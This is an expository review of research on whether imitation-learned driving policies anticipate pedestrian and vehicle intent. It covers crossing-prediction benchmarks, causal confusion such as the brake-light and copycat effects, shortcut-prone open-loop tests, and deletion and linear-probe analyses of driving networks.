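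Researchers still use this test, so they can compare recent models with older ones. *TrajFusionNet+* (2026) describes a model that predicts crossings on JAAD and PIE one to two seconds ahead, from the same half-second of video.

*Adaptive Cross-Modal Fusion with Sparse Attention for Pedestrian Crossing Intention Prediction* (2026) reports 91% accuracy on the full JAAD dataset for a model called ADAPT. In 2021, Kotseruba and colleagues tested existing models, the best of which reached 84%, and reported better results from their own new model. One of the models at 84%, a recurrent network called SFRNN, had 54% precision and 84% recall, compared with 74% and 78% for ADAPT. Both sets of figures imply that about 18% of the samples were crossings, so a program that never predicted a crossing would be 82% accurate.

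For 1,000 pedestrians, 180 of whom cross, SFRNN misses about 29 crossings and ADAPT about 40. ADAPT's whole gain in accuracy comes from false alarms, which fall from about 129 to 49. If crossings and non-crossings count equally, it improves on SFRNN by about two percentage points. Fewer false alarms are useful, but ADAPT's 91% accuracy does not mean that it is better at noticing who is about to step out. It could probably be adjusted to predict crossings more readily, so that it missed fewer but raised more false alarms. On PIE, two other recent models in the same comparison, PFRN and Global PCPA, find only 73 to 74% of crossings, compared with 90% for I3D in 2021.

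These models also do worse on datasets they weren't trained on. *Assessing Cross-dataset Generalization of Pedestrian Crossing Predictors* (2022) trains models on PIE and tests them on JAAD, then does the reverse, and all of them lose performance. *TrajFusionNet* (2025) notes that PIE covers only Toronto in clear weather, so a model could easily learn habits of that city's streets along with more general signs of intent. Training on both datasets, as *TrajFusionNet+* does in one comparison, gives a model more variety, but a test on the same two datasets can't show how it would do somewhere new. A better test might be the dataset from *Pedestrian Intention and Trajectory Prediction in Unstructured Traffic Using IDD-PeD* (2025), which covers more chaotic streets and has labels for pedestrians' attention and group behaviour.

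Vision-language models might work better on unfamiliar streets because they learn from collections of images and text far larger than two driving datasets. *Seeing Beyond Frames* (2025) uses Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to predict crossings from video without training it for the task. *Decoding Pedestrian Crossing Intention from Egocentric Vision via Vision Language Models* (2026) lists other uses, such as having a large model label training data for a smaller one. *Pedestrian Intention Prediction via Vision-Language Foundation Models* (Azarmi, Rezaei and Wang, 2025) reports that these models outperform conventional ones on JAAD, PIE and a third dataset. Adding the car's speed, changes in speed and wording about time to the prompt improved accuracy by up to 19.8%.

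That gain is hard to interpret. Drivers slow down when they expect somebody to cross, so the car's speed in recorded driving partly reflects the driver's prediction. A model that receives the speed could predict the crossing from the driver's reaction, without using any information about the pedestrian. Speed may also be a legitimate cue, because pedestrians are more willing to cross in front of a slowing car. Optical flow is ambiguous in the same way because it shows how fast the camera is moving, which may account for some of I3D's success. Once a policy is driving, its own decisions determine the speed, so the speed no longer reflects a human driver's judgement.

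### What an imitator could learn from the same streets

Most of these models learned from labels of who crossed or who seemed to want to, whereas an imitation model learns only from the driver's reaction. The benchmark scores therefore don't measure how well imitation works, and could overstate or understate it. Imitation might do worse because the driver's reaction is a weaker signal than a label, or better because a fleet passes far more pedestrians than the 1,842 in PIE.

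The claim that imitators learn intent depends partly on recordings containing useful cues, and the experiments with people show that they do, at least by day and in dry weather. From a few seconds of dashboard video, PIE's raters recognised almost everyone who went on to cross and ruled out more than 400 others. The masking experiment suggests that many of these cues come from the pedestrian's body, which a list of positions leaves out.

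But drivers' reactions group pedestrians differently from PIE's labels. Suppose one person at the kerb wants to cross but will let the car pass, and another is waiting for a bus. Many drivers would carry on past both. A policy doesn't need to distinguish the two people to copy those drivers, even if the difference is obvious. It only needs to separate people who will step out from people who won't, which is enough to avoid collisions. It would learn to recognise people waiting for a gap if the drivers in its recordings stopped for them, so how much it learns about what pedestrians want depends partly on how courteous those drivers were.

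If a car drives past somebody who was hoping to cross, it may have failed to detect the person's intention, or it may have copied drivers who noticed and didn't yield. Researchers can't distinguish these explanations from the car's behaviour, only by probing inside the network.

### Animals near the road

Little comparable work exists on animals. There seems to be no dataset like PIE that films many encounters with deer, dogs or birds and records what each animal did next. *Animal Interaction with Autonomous Mobility Systems* (2025) describes research on animals and autonomous vehicles as scattered across disciplines, with little synthesis. It also notes that traffic speed, noise and lighting affect whether animals cross, and that species differ in how they avoid roads and adapt to them. Cues that help predict crossing in one species may therefore not work for another.

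*Computer Vision based Animal Collision Avoidance Framework for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) describes a program that detects animals and follows the centre of each one from frame to frame to calculate its direction of movement. If an animal near the lane is moving towards it, the program alerts the vehicle before the animal enters. Because the program only extends the animal's current motion, it would give no warning of a deer standing on the verge until the deer set off, even if the deer looked tense.

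Researchers could measure how well drivers predict a deer's behaviour by repeating much of the pedestrian work with animals. They could stop each video a second or two before it shows whether the animal crosses, and ask experienced drivers to predict what happens. They could also hide the animal's head or legs, as Schmidt and Färber did with pedestrians. Asking raters what the animal wants would be less reliable than it was in PIE, whose raters had all been pedestrians themselves.

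## Braking for the wrong reason: experiments on false cues

A pedestrian's movements can give a driver enough warning to brake, but a policy trained to imitate that driver may learn to brake in response to something else. This is called causal confusion, and it happens when the policy relies on a signal that accompanies the right action but isn't a reason for it. Such a policy doesn't read anyone's intent, even if its error on the recordings is close to zero in an open-loop test.

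### A light on the dashboard

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the standard example. Two identical networks learn to drive from the same recordings. One receives images of the windscreen and dashboard, and the other receives the same images with the dashboard masked out. The dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. The network with the unmasked images learns to brake only when the light is on, and it drives badly. The other network's images show only the road, so it learns to brake for pedestrians.

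These two cars are hypothetical, but a made-up recording shows why the problem is real. Suppose the recording has 1,000 frames and the driver stops once for a pedestrian. The light comes on one frame after the driver starts to brake and goes out one frame after the driver stops braking.

| Scene | Frames | Driver | Policy that follows the pedestrian | Policy that follows the light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
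| Nobody in the way, light off | 969 | Drives | Drives | Drives |
| Pedestrian in the way, light on | 29 | Brakes | Brakes | Brakes |
| Pedestrian steps out, light still off | 1 | Brakes | Brakes | Drives |
| Pedestrian gone, light still on | 1 | Drives | Drives | Brakes |

The policy that follows the light agrees with the driver in 99.8% of the frames. If the light reacted within a single frame, the last two scenes would never appear in the recording. The two policies would then fit the recording equally well, and we could not distinguish them by collecting more driving of the same kind.

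When the policy drives, the scene with a pedestrian and no brake light lasts much longer than one frame. Because the light is off, the policy doesn't brake, so the light stays off. In the recordings, the driver always braked at once, which turned the light on. Causal confusion is therefore harmless while a human drives, and it becomes dangerous through distribution shift, when the policy's own actions start to determine what it observes.

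That is also why the extra information made the policy worse. The light comes on because the driver brakes, but in the recordings it correlates with braking almost as strongly as the pedestrian's presence does, and it is probably easier to detect. A network trained without the dashboard in view can't learn to rely on the light.

### Choosing the causes by experiment

De Haan and colleagues experimented with simpler tasks: MountainCar, in which a weak car has to get up a hill; Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot; and three Atari games. The demonstrators were programs trained by reinforcement learning. Some of the imitators also received the demonstrator's previous action, which in the games appeared as a small number in a corner of the screen. This number had the same role as the brake light.

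All the policies had almost no error on demonstrations held back from training. But the policies that received the previous action needed many more demonstrations to score as well as the others, or never did. In Pong, they played worse even though they had lower error on the held-back demonstrations.

The researchers couldn't identify the false cue from statistics on the recordings, so they had to intervene. In MountainCar, the false cue shared 0.65 bits of information with the demonstrator's action, while the two true causes shared 0.38 and 0.71. Given the previous state and action, all three shared less than 0.03 bits with it, so a standard statistical test would have ruled out all three as causes.

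Their method first describes each scene by n separate factors. Any subset of these could be the true causes, which gives 2ⁿ possible causal graphs. Training a separate policy for each would take far too long, so they train one network on all of them:

minimise the average of ℓ(f([X ⊙ G, G]), A) over random G

Here X is the list of factors, A is the demonstrator's action, and G is a list of n zeros and ones. Multiplying X by G hides the factors marked zero. The network also receives G, which distinguishes a hidden factor from one whose value is zero. After training, fixing G gives the policy for that graph.

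The researchers then let the network act with different choices of G and record the score of each episode. A linear regression estimates how much each factor adds to the score, and the method tries promising graphs more often until it settles on one. Pong had 30 factors and so about a billion possible graphs, but the regression estimates only one weight per factor because it assumes that the factors' contributions add up.

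On MountainCar and Hopper, the method identified the true causes and scored almost as well as policies that had never received the false cue. It needed only tens of episodes, while GAIL, which lets an imitator practise until its behaviour matches the demonstrations, needed about 1,500 on Hopper. The method recovered all of the performance lost to the false cue in Pong and one other game, and part of it in the third. Dropout, a less demanding remedy that randomly hides inputs during training, helped less and improved results in only one of the three games.

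The method can also use the demonstrator's answers about what to do in the situations where the candidate policies disagree most. DAgger, which also relies on an expert's answers, works against false cues because the learner's mistakes produce the missing scenes, such as a pedestrian in the road with the brake light off. But DAgger needed hundreds of answers on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper to reach a similar score. The targeted questions required far fewer, though they didn't work on the Atari games.

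Trying out causal graphs on a car means running some policies that ignore pedestrians, so the trials have to take place in a simulator. The method also needs the scene cleanly separated into factors. When the researchers scrambled the three MountainCar factors together, the score after trials fell from −137 to −145, and the score after questions fell from −140 to −165. A street scene is much harder to separate. For the Atari games, a second network compressed each picture into 30 or 50 numbers from which it could redraw the picture reasonably well. A pedestrian's turned head takes up so little of a street image that such a network could easily leave it out, and the search could then never identify it as a cause.

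### A car that stops and does not restart

*Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2019) reports causal confusion in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. The policy received one camera image, the car's speed and a navigation command. It needed the speed because a single image doesn't show how fast the car is going. But in the recordings, a stationary car nearly always remains stationary in the next frame. The policy learned to associate low speed with no acceleration, so it stopped too often and had trouble starting again. The researchers call this the inertia problem.

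Among policies trained on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of driving, the one trained on 10 hours did best in most tests. The share of trips that failed because the car stood still rose with the amount of training data. One reason may be that all the hours came from a single town with 2.9 km of roads, so the later ones added little variety. Recordings from a real fleet would add more variety, but also many more frames of cars waiting at traffic lights.

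Their remedy was to make the part of the network that processes images also predict the car's speed during training. This encourages it to detect things that affect speed, such as traffic lights, curves and free space ahead, and it needs no extra labelling because every recording already contains the speed. The change raised the share of trips completed in an unfamiliar town and weather from 66% to 90% on empty streets, from 54% to 56% in regular traffic and from 13% to 24% in dense traffic. However, some cars still failed to restart after stopping.

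The results also varied with chance, because training starts from random settings and presents the examples in random order. Codevilla and colleagues trained the same network twelve times and estimated that the success rate in dense traffic could change by up to 42%. Starting from a network already trained on ordinary photographs reduced this variation only to 38% in dense traffic, but from 23% to 4% on empty streets. Two policies that differed only in their random seed failed in opposite ways. One often ran into other vehicles, while the other tended to stop when nothing threatened it. One would expect this if several policies fit the recordings about equally well and chance determines which one training finds.

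The policies also reacted better to cars of common models and colours, although a car's colour should not affect braking. If most of the braking examples in its training data involve a few kinds of vehicle, a network can learn to recognise those vehicles instead of obstacles in general.

None of these tests could show whether a policy reads intent. CARLA's pedestrians crossed at random moments without warning, so there was no cue to learn. The demonstrator was a program that responded to distance, slowing for visible pedestrians within 15 metres and stopping for those within 5.

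The same problem has occurred in a real car. In *Urban Driving with Conditional Imitation Learning*, Hawke, Shen and colleagues (2019) trained a policy on about 30 hours of human driving at Wayve, a London company, and tested it on European city streets. When the network received the car's current speed as an input, it learned to output the same speed, and the car couldn't start from a standstill. Extra cameras caused a similar problem because the network came to rely on irrelevant details in the side views.

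To address this, Wayve added random noise to the risky inputs in about half of the training examples. The network could use these inputs when they were accurate, but it also had to learn to drive without them. Hawke and colleagues report that this let the network use information about motion without merely repeating its speed. They preferred this method to searching over causal graphs because it remains practical with many inputs. However, it doesn't identify the true causes, and a developer has to know which inputs to corrupt.

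### Copying the previous action

A policy can infer what the driver just did from two consecutive images, even without a dashboard light or a speedometer, because changes in the scene show whether the car is moving, braking or turning. In *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) call a policy that repeats the driver's previous action a copycat. They argue that copycats arise when the driver's actions change slowly and the recent images reveal those actions.

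Suppose a driver waits 30 seconds at a red light and then drives for 10 seconds, and the policy makes ten decisions a second. A copycat gets 399 of the 400 decisions right. It misses only the decision to start, so it never moves.

Copying the previous action also weakens the training signal in the kerb example, where drivers braked at 4 m/s² in 20 of 100 scenes and learning the cue cut the error from 2.56 to zero. If each scene lasts 30 frames, a policy that repeats the driver's previous action is wrong only in the first braking frame of the 20 scenes, so its error is 20 × 16 / 3,000, or about 0.11. Learning the cue can then reduce the error by only a twenty-fourth as much as before. In a closed-loop test, the policy would hit all 20 pedestrians because there would be no driver to start the braking that it copies.

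Wen and colleagues tested whether imitators copy their own previous actions in six simulated robot tasks. They trained a small network to predict each action from the nine before it. If imitators copy, their actions should be easier to predict than the demonstrator's, and they were in all six tasks. Compared with the demonstrator, the prediction error was about 3 times smaller for an imitator controlling a running robot and 38 times smaller for one controlling a humanoid. The more predictable imitators also tended to score worse, and some never got the running robot to move.

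The easiest remedy is to drop the history. De Haan and colleagues cite a test by Dequan Wang and others in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*, in which two otherwise identical policies drove with and without a record of the car's past positions:

| | With past positions | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Error on recorded driving (perplexity) | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Distance | 145 | 269 |
| Interventions | 2.9 | 1.3 |
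| Collisions | 6.5 | 3.4 |

The policy without the car's own past positions was worse at predicting the recordings but much better at driving. Dropping past images as well would make intent harder to read, because it would remove most evidence of how other people are moving. A single frame can't show a slowing gait, or the glance at the car and then the other way that Theisen and colleagues observed in people about to cross.

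Wen and colleagues try to keep the history and remove only the false cue. They train a second network to predict the previous action from the policy's internal representation, and they train the policy to prevent that prediction. Some information about the previous action is worth keeping, since a driver who was braking a moment ago is usually right to be braking now. The second network therefore also receives the correct next action, so the policy only has to remove information about the previous action that the next action doesn't already provide. They report significantly better results on their robot tasks. The method needs no expert and no trial driving, but training two opposed networks takes careful tuning, and it only removes a false cue that the developer has already identified.

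### Good scores with the cameras off

In 2023, two groups showed that models could score well on a common open-loop test by using this kind of shortcut. The test uses nuScenes, a public collection of city driving, and measures how far a planned path lies from the one the driver took over the next three seconds. *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* (Zhai, Feng and colleagues, 2023) describes a small network that received the car's past path and motion but no camera or lidar data. Its average distance from the driver's path was about 20% smaller than that of planners that used such data.

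Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, removed the past path, because a human driver had produced it. Their network, Ego-MLP, received only the route command and the ego status, meaning the car's own speed, acceleration and heading. They compared it with VAD, an end-to-end planner that uses cameras, and added a measure of how often a planned path ran into the kerb:

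| Planner | Distance from driver's path | Collisions | Kerb collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight on at the current speed | 0.83 m | 1.08% | 8.62% |
| Ego-MLP | 0.35 m | 0.37% | 2.93% |
| VAD with cameras and ego status | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% |
| The same VAD with blank images | 0.46 m | 0.54% | 3.71% |
| VAD with cameras but no ego status | 1.25 m | 1.09% | 3.82% |

With blank images, VAD detected no objects, but its paths were on average only 9 centimetres further from the driver's. When the speed input was halved and the cameras were working normally, its paths were 3.19 metres from the driver's. So the plan depended mostly on ego status, the data about the car's own motion.

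Much of this success is not worrying, because drivers were going straight in 73.9% of the data and a car's speed is a good predictor of where it will be three seconds later, whoever is driving. Acceleration is more troubling because the driver may already have begun to brake for a pedestrian. The car's deceleration then reveals the driver's decision, as the dashboard light does, and the planner can match the driver's path without detecting the pedestrian.

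Ego status also seems to reduce what a network learns from images. Li and colleagues trained their own simple planner with and without it. The planner's image features were most active ahead of the car when it was trained without ego status, but close around the car and often behind it when ego status was included. Those areas contain little useful information for most driving decisions.

Open-loop scores can still be useful if the test is better designed. *End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* (2024) argues that open-loop testing is fast and informative, and attributes the misleading results to the choice of scenes and measures. Ego-MLP did worse than VAD on kerb collisions, which supports this view. However, avoiding kerbs only requires a planner to see the road. Testing whether it reads intent would require recordings with many scenes in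 which a pedestrian gives a cue before the driver has reacted.

### Causes that the camera missed

In the dashboard example, the true cause was visible in the recording, but sometimes it isn't recorded at all. A driver may brake on hearing a child shout from behind a parked van, or on seeing a cyclist through a side window that no camera covers. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) treats this as a problem of hidden confounders, which are unrecorded causes that affect both the driver's action and something in the recording. It says that in the brake-light case, the hazard makes the driver brake and also turns on the light. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) gives the same account.

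When the cause of braking is hidden, a policy learns the wrong behavior whether or not it has access to history. Suppose drivers brake at one parked van in five because of a sound that the car doesn't record. A policy that receives single images will learn to brake slightly at every parked van. If the policy also has history, it will learn to wait until braking has begun and then continue it. The start of the braking can't be predicted from the images, so copying the previous action is the best way to match these recordings.

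More recordings of the same kind don't help, and neither does searching over causal graphs, because the search can only choose among recorded factors. Adding sensors can help. For example, Tesla's network receives audio, which might capture the shout. Another option is to show the expert only what the car recorded and ask what to do. The expert's answers would then depend on information the policy also has, but they would probably be more cautious than real driving, and someone would have to pay for the expert's time.

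Some training methods deliberately give the demonstrator information that the imitator lacks. CARLA's demonstrator had access to the exact positions of all cars and pedestrians. This makes its driving safer, but a camera-based imitator can end up copying actions whose causes aren't visible in its images.

### Larger models in 2025 and 2026

Recent research suggests that the problem remains, although one might expect models much larger than the small networks in the early experiments to learn enough about traffic to avoid it. *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* (2025) calls causal confusion a persistent challenge in imitation learning, and lists remedies from hiding past motion to reinforcement learning. *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025) attributes the problem to the usual design of end-to-end planners, which mixes ego status with information about the scene.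 Its planner processes the two separately before combining them. On nuScenes, this planner relied much less on ego status, though the separation can make it harder to train the network on several tasks at once. In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that removing other vehicles in simulation made driving models do worse, even when it should have made the task easier.

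The largest models in these tests combine vision and language, so they have learned from much more than human driving. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) asked 13 of them, including 10 built for driving, which objects in a scene affected the car. At a green light with a pedestrian beside the crossing and a van parked on the shoulder, the light is the active cause and the van is a distractor. The pedestrian is "dormant", because a single step could make them matter. A model has the causes wrong if it brakes for parked vans or ignores the pedestrian until they take that step.

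Guessing would score about 46%, since about five in six questions had two possible answers and the rest had four. The best model answered 70.6% correctly, and four did worse than guessing. Driving models scored between 2 and 34 percentage points lower than general models built on the same language model, so training them to drive had made them worse at these questions. They may only have become worse at answering questions, but the researchers also asked the models to plan new paths in altered scenes, such as one where the light was red. Most either overreacted or planned the same path as before.

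These results depend on the benchmark's causal graph of each scene. A language model drafted the graphs, and human reviewers corrected 46% of the drafts. The reference paths for altered scenes are also synthetic, because nobody can record what a driver would have done if, for example, the light had been red.

Asking a model to explain itself may not help much. Oh and Lee (2026), in *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason*, trained models of 1 to 7 billion parameters on videos of accidents. Before choosing whether to stop, slow down or keep going, some of the models had to explain what would have prevented the accident. This mostly made them more cautious. One model's success rate rose from 22% to 46% in scenes where it should have stopped, but fell from 59% to 45% in scenes where it should have kept going. A model that slowed to a crawl whenever anyone was at the kerb would produce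 the same pattern.

Oh and Lee then masked objects in the videos, much as the dashboard example masks the light. People changed their decision only when the mask covered the cause of the accident, but the models changed theirs about as often when it covered something irrelevant. Some of the changes could be due to the unfamiliar look of the mask, so a better test would replace the object with ordinary street scenery. The models are also small by 2026 standards. Still, a model that had learned to brake for the pedestrian should have changed its decision more often when the pedestrian was masked than when a parked car was.

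## Inside the network: whether imitators predict what others will do

When a car slows for a pedestrian, its behaviour alone often can't show whether the model predicted that the pedestrian would cross. To investigate further, researchers can delete a road user from the model's input and see whether the output changes, or search the network's internal activations for a forecast of what the road user will do next.

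### Deleting road users from the scene

The masking test by Oh and Lee had a predecessor at Honda. In *Who Make Drivers Stop?*, Li, Chan and Chen (2020) trained a network to predict from about one second of video whether the human driver would go or stop. They counted yielding and steering around something as stopping. This is behaviour cloning with only two actions. The training labels recorded what the driver did but not which road user caused it.

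When the network predicted a stop, the researchers deleted one vehicle or pedestrian at a time and filled in the gap. They took the road user whose deletion most raised the score for "go" to be the cause, and compared it with the cause that human annotators had marked:

| Reason for stopping | Correct cause found | Random choice |
|---|---|---|
| Congestion | 81.0% | 5.5% |
| Crossing vehicle | 43.0% | 15.1% |
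| Parked vehicle | 39.8% | 6.4% |
| Crossing pedestrian | 27.0% | 7.1% |

The scoring is strict because it averages over ten requirements for how closely the detected outline must match the annotators'. Under the most lenient requirement, the figure for pedestrians rises to 35.7%. That is well above chance, but the test had only 84 pedestrian frames, and the method still picked the wrong road user in most of them.

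After a wrong pick, the network may have relied on something other than the pedestrian, which would be causal confusion, or the deletion may have given a misleading result. If three people are crossing, the driver has to stop even after one of them is deleted, so no single deletion reveals the cause. Filling in the gap could also distort the people next to it, which made everyone in a group look important.

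In one failure, at a four-way stop, the network could not predict which car would move first, and the method picked the wrong one. Li and colleagues concluded that a model should explicitly represent the intentions of drivers and other road users. In their experiment, copying when people stopped had not been enough to learn who would go next. A follow-up, *DROID* (2021), redesigned the driver model but kept the driver's response as the only training signal.

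In *Causal Agents*, Roelofs, Sun and colleagues (2022) at Google and Waymo instead deleted road users that should not matter. Five people watched each scene and marked everyone who might influence the car carrying the sensors. The researchers kept every road user marked by at least one person, which averaged only 13% of road users. They deleted the rest and had several models predict the car's path again.

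The prediction error changed by 25 to 38%, depending on the model. This figure counts improvements as well as deteriorations, so it overstates how much the predictions worsened. For the MultiPath++ model, the error changed by an average of 14 centimetres per scene, but the average error rose only from 37.6 to 39.5 centimetres. The error changed little in most scenes, but by as much as 8 metres in a few.

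The models separated relevant from irrelevant road users to some extent. Deleting relevant ones changed the error almost three times as much as deleting the same number of irrelevant ones. Roelofs and colleagues suggest that the irrelevant ones still mattered because the models partly inferred where the road was from the vehicles on it, although they also received a map. Training on more data made the models less sensitive to the deletions, and so did randomly deleting stationary road users during training.

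Deleting a cyclist from a model's input can show that its output depends on the cyclist, but not whether the model predicts that the cyclist will turn. Researchers have to examine the activations to find that out.

### How a linear probe works

Jeon and colleagues trained a small policy by behaviour cloning on up to 80,000 scenes from Waymo's public motion dataset, and a second policy by reinforcement learning in a simulator. They then tested whether each policy's activations contained a forecast of where other vehicles were going.

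They first froze the policy, so that nothing they did afterwards could change how it drove. They ran it on many scenes and stored its activations for each surrounding vehicle, a list of 128 numbers. They also divided the area around the ego vehicle, 100 metres by 100, into a grid of 8 by 8 cells, and noted which cell each vehicle had reached 1, 2, 3 and 4 seconds later. The probe's task was to predict that cell from the stored activations. It gives each cell l a score

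w_l · h + b_l

where h is the list of activations, w_l is a list of weights for that cell and b_l is a constant. The cell with the highest score is the prediction. Training adjusts only the weights and constants. Because such a probe can only add up weighted activations, it has little ability to work out a forecast of its own, and a good score suggests that the policy had already done most of the work.

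But a vehicle's present motion already reveals a lot about where it will be in a second, so the researchers trained another probe on the policy's raw input. The difference between the two probes' scores measures how much easier the policy makes it to predict the vehicle's movement. The score is F1, which combines precision and recall, averaged over the cells so that rarely visited cells count as much as common ones.

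### Forecasts that improve and then level off

For the cloned policy, the probe's F1 score for the future positions of surrounding vehicles stayed below 10%. A similar probe for the ego vehicle's future position scored above 50%. So the policy's activations contain a fairly clear plan for its own car but little information about where other cars will go.

The table shows how much each probe gained over the raw input, in percentage points of F1, and how often the policy hit another vehicle in simulated scenes that it had not trained on:

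| Policy | Training scenes | Collisions with vehicles | Gain, 1 second ahead | Gain, 4 seconds ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned | 100 | 18.3% | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| Cloned | 10,000 | 7.3% | 7.0 | 1.9 |
| Cloned | 80,000 | 7.3% | 6.1 | 1.6 |
| Reinforcement-learned | 100 | 9.1% | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| Reinforcement-learned | 1,000 | 6.0% | 7.3 | 6.8 |
| Reinforcement-learned | 10,000 | 2.3% | 5.6 | −0.8 |

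The cloned policy's forecasts stopped improving at about 10,000 scenes, and its driving levelled off at around 20,000. Most of the gain was in forecasts one second ahead, which leave a car little time to react. At 10,000 scenes, forecast accuracy had improved by 12.8 points for vehicles going straight but by only 8.0 points for vehicles turning, although another driver's intent matters most when they are turning.

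More training data taught the policy which vehicles to ignore. With 100 training scenes, the probe's advantage over the raw input barely depended on how near a vehicle would be a second later. With 10,000 or more, the advantage was clearly larger for vehicles that would be close. But among these nearby vehicles, the policy still represented those moving away as well as those closing in. Distance is easy to read from the input, but identifying the vehicle that is about to become a problem requires a forecast.

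These results apply to a narrow kind of prediction. The policies received lists of numbers about vehicles and the road, with no camera images, pedestrians or animals, so they could not learn from cues such as a turned head or a raised foot. The simulator could not handle traffic lights or overpasses, and excluding scenes that contained either reduced the dataset from over 400,000 scenes to about 90,000. Each grid cell is also 12.5 metres wide, more than three traffic lanes, so a pedestrian who stepped off the kerb would usually still be in the same cell a second later.

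The cloned policy was also small, at 1.4 million parameters, and drove poorly, hitting another vehicle in about 7% of nine-second scenes. A larger policy might forecast better. However, the paper's list of inputs includes a "goal position" for each surrounding vehicle but no current position. This is probably a slip for "current position", but if it is correct, the policies' inputs included where the other vehicles were heading, which makes the low scores even more surprising.

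### One second before a collision

Average scores could hide good forecasts in the few moments that matter, so Jeon and colleagues compared the probe's output before collisions with its average over whole episodes. A policy that anticipated a collision should have produced a strong signal around the other vehicle three or four seconds before it. In the cloned policy, the signal was weak and spread out until the last ten steps, or one second, when it became concentrated near the ego vehicle.

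One second is very little time. A car travelling at 50 km/h that starts to brake at 4 m/s² one second away from a stationary obstacle hits it at about 33 km/h. Swerving might still work, but the car would have no time to slow gently, as people expect of a driver who has anticipated the obstacle.

But the analysis covers only episodes that ended in a collision, so it leaves out any episodes in which the policy forecast danger in time and braked. The late signal may therefore explain these collisions without being typical of how the policy handles danger. Near misses would be a useful comparison. If the signal rose earlier in those, the forecasts would probably be helping the policy avoid collisions.

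In the same study, the researchers randomly deleted vehicles from 10,000 scenes. When only the ego vehicle was left, both policies ran off the road more often and made less progress towards their goals. This is consistent with the policies using other vehicles for something besides predicting them. They may have been using traffic to locate the road, as Roelofs and colleagues suspect of their models. But empty roads are also rare in the dataset, so the result could be ordinary distribution shift. The effect shrank as training data increased, which fits both explanations.

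### Better driving without longer forecasts

A policy that collides less does not necessarily predict better. As the reinforcement-learned policy's training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 scenes, its collision rate fell from 6.0% to 2.3%, but its advantage over the raw input in predicting what others would do four seconds ahead disappeared. With 10,000 scenes, it was a much better driver than the cloned policy trained on the same number, reaching its goal 99% of the time compared with 62%.

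A policy that can correct its course ten times a second may not need to forecast four seconds ahead. If so, a low collision rate is poor evidence that a policy represents what others will do. Alternatively, the raw input may have been harder to improve on. The reinforcement-learned policy practised among copies of itself, whose movements seem easier to predict than people's, and this would leave less for the policy's own processing to add. The two policies also had different inputs, since the cloned one received five moments in time and the other only one.

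The reinforcement-learned policy showed the same late signal before collisions as the cloned one, though it had so few collisions that much of the grid had too little data to analyse. Reinforcement learning made this policy safer, but there is no evidence that it made the signal appear earlier.

The study also includes SMART, an imitation model trained to predict the paths of all vehicles at once, not only the ego vehicle's actions. Its advantage over the raw input held steady or rose slightly from one second to four, while the cloned policy's shrank. This supports the argument, made earlier about separate prediction modules, that a model learns more about other road users when their behaviour is part of the training signal. However, the models also differ in other ways, including how much of the past they receive, so the training signal may not fully explain the result.

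### Why a readable signal may go unused

A successful probe shows that information is present in the activations. The policy may still ignore it when choosing an action. Suppose a layer contains two numbers. The first, h₁, is 1 when a pedestrian is in the road, and the second, h₂, is 1 when a pedestrian at the kerb has turned to look at the car. The next layer computes braking as

4 × h₁ + 0 × h₂

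A probe can detect every turned head from h₂, but h₂ has no effect on how the car brakes. Networks can easily end up with unused information like this, for example if they were first trained on ordinary photographs in which it mattered which way people were facing.

A linear probe can also miss information that later layers of the policy use, if a weighted sum can't extract it. So the low F1 scores don't prove that the cloned policy has no better forecasts.

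To find out whether a policy uses a signal, researchers have to change the signal and see what else changes. Jeon and colleagues did this with the probe's own weights. They took the activations g for one surrounding vehicle in an early layer and replaced them with

g′ = g + (α / |S|) Σ_s w_l^s

Here w_l^s is the probe's list of weights for cell l at future time s, |S| is the number of future times and α sets the strength of the change. The addition shifts the activations in the direction that the probe maps to "this vehicle will be in cell l". The rest of the network then runs as usual, and a second probe reads the ego vehicle's plan from a later layer.

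In some trials the researchers altered a forecast, for instance by placing another vehicle in the ego vehicle's path, to see whether the plan would adapt. In others they corrected a wrong forecast to see whether the plan would improve. The cloned policy's plan changed as it should have in 28 of 43 trials of the first kind and 8 of 16 of the second, or 36 of 59 overall. The totals for the other models were similar, at 37 of 58 for the reinforcement-learned policy and 40 of 64 for SMART.

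This is the best evidence in the study that an imitator's forecasts influence what it plans. The cloned policy's forecasts are weak, but it does seem to use them, though unevenly. It changed its route in 20 of 23 trials and slowed down in 4 of 5, but sped up in only 4 of the 15 trials that called for it. A small increase in speed might not have moved the plan into a new grid cell, but the reinforcement-learned policy sped up in 11 of 16 trials on the same grid.

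The 36 cases are changes in a plan that a probe decoded from the activations, and the researchers did not measure whether the car would have steered or braked differently. They also did not establish a baseline by counting how often pushing the forecast towards a random cell would have passed as a success. They tried random pushes in a few examples, which left the plan unchanged in some and spoiled it in others. A result of 36 out of 59 would be strong evidence if random pushes passed one time in ten, but much weaker evidence if they passed half the time.

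### Models with cameras

Pedestrians show their intent mostly through their bodies, so probing for it requires a model that receives images. No published study seems to have probed a camera-based driving policy for whether a pedestrian is about to cross, but several have done similar enough work to show that it could be done.

*Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) compares linear probes with the models' own answers to questions about a scene, such as how many objects it contains or how they are oriented. A wrong answer counts as a perceptual failure if the relevant information can't be read from the activations, and as a cognitive failure if a probe can read it. Both kinds occurred, and cognitive failures were more common for some questions about counting and orientation. The cognitive failures are examples of information that is readable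 but not properly used, although answering questions is a different task from driving.

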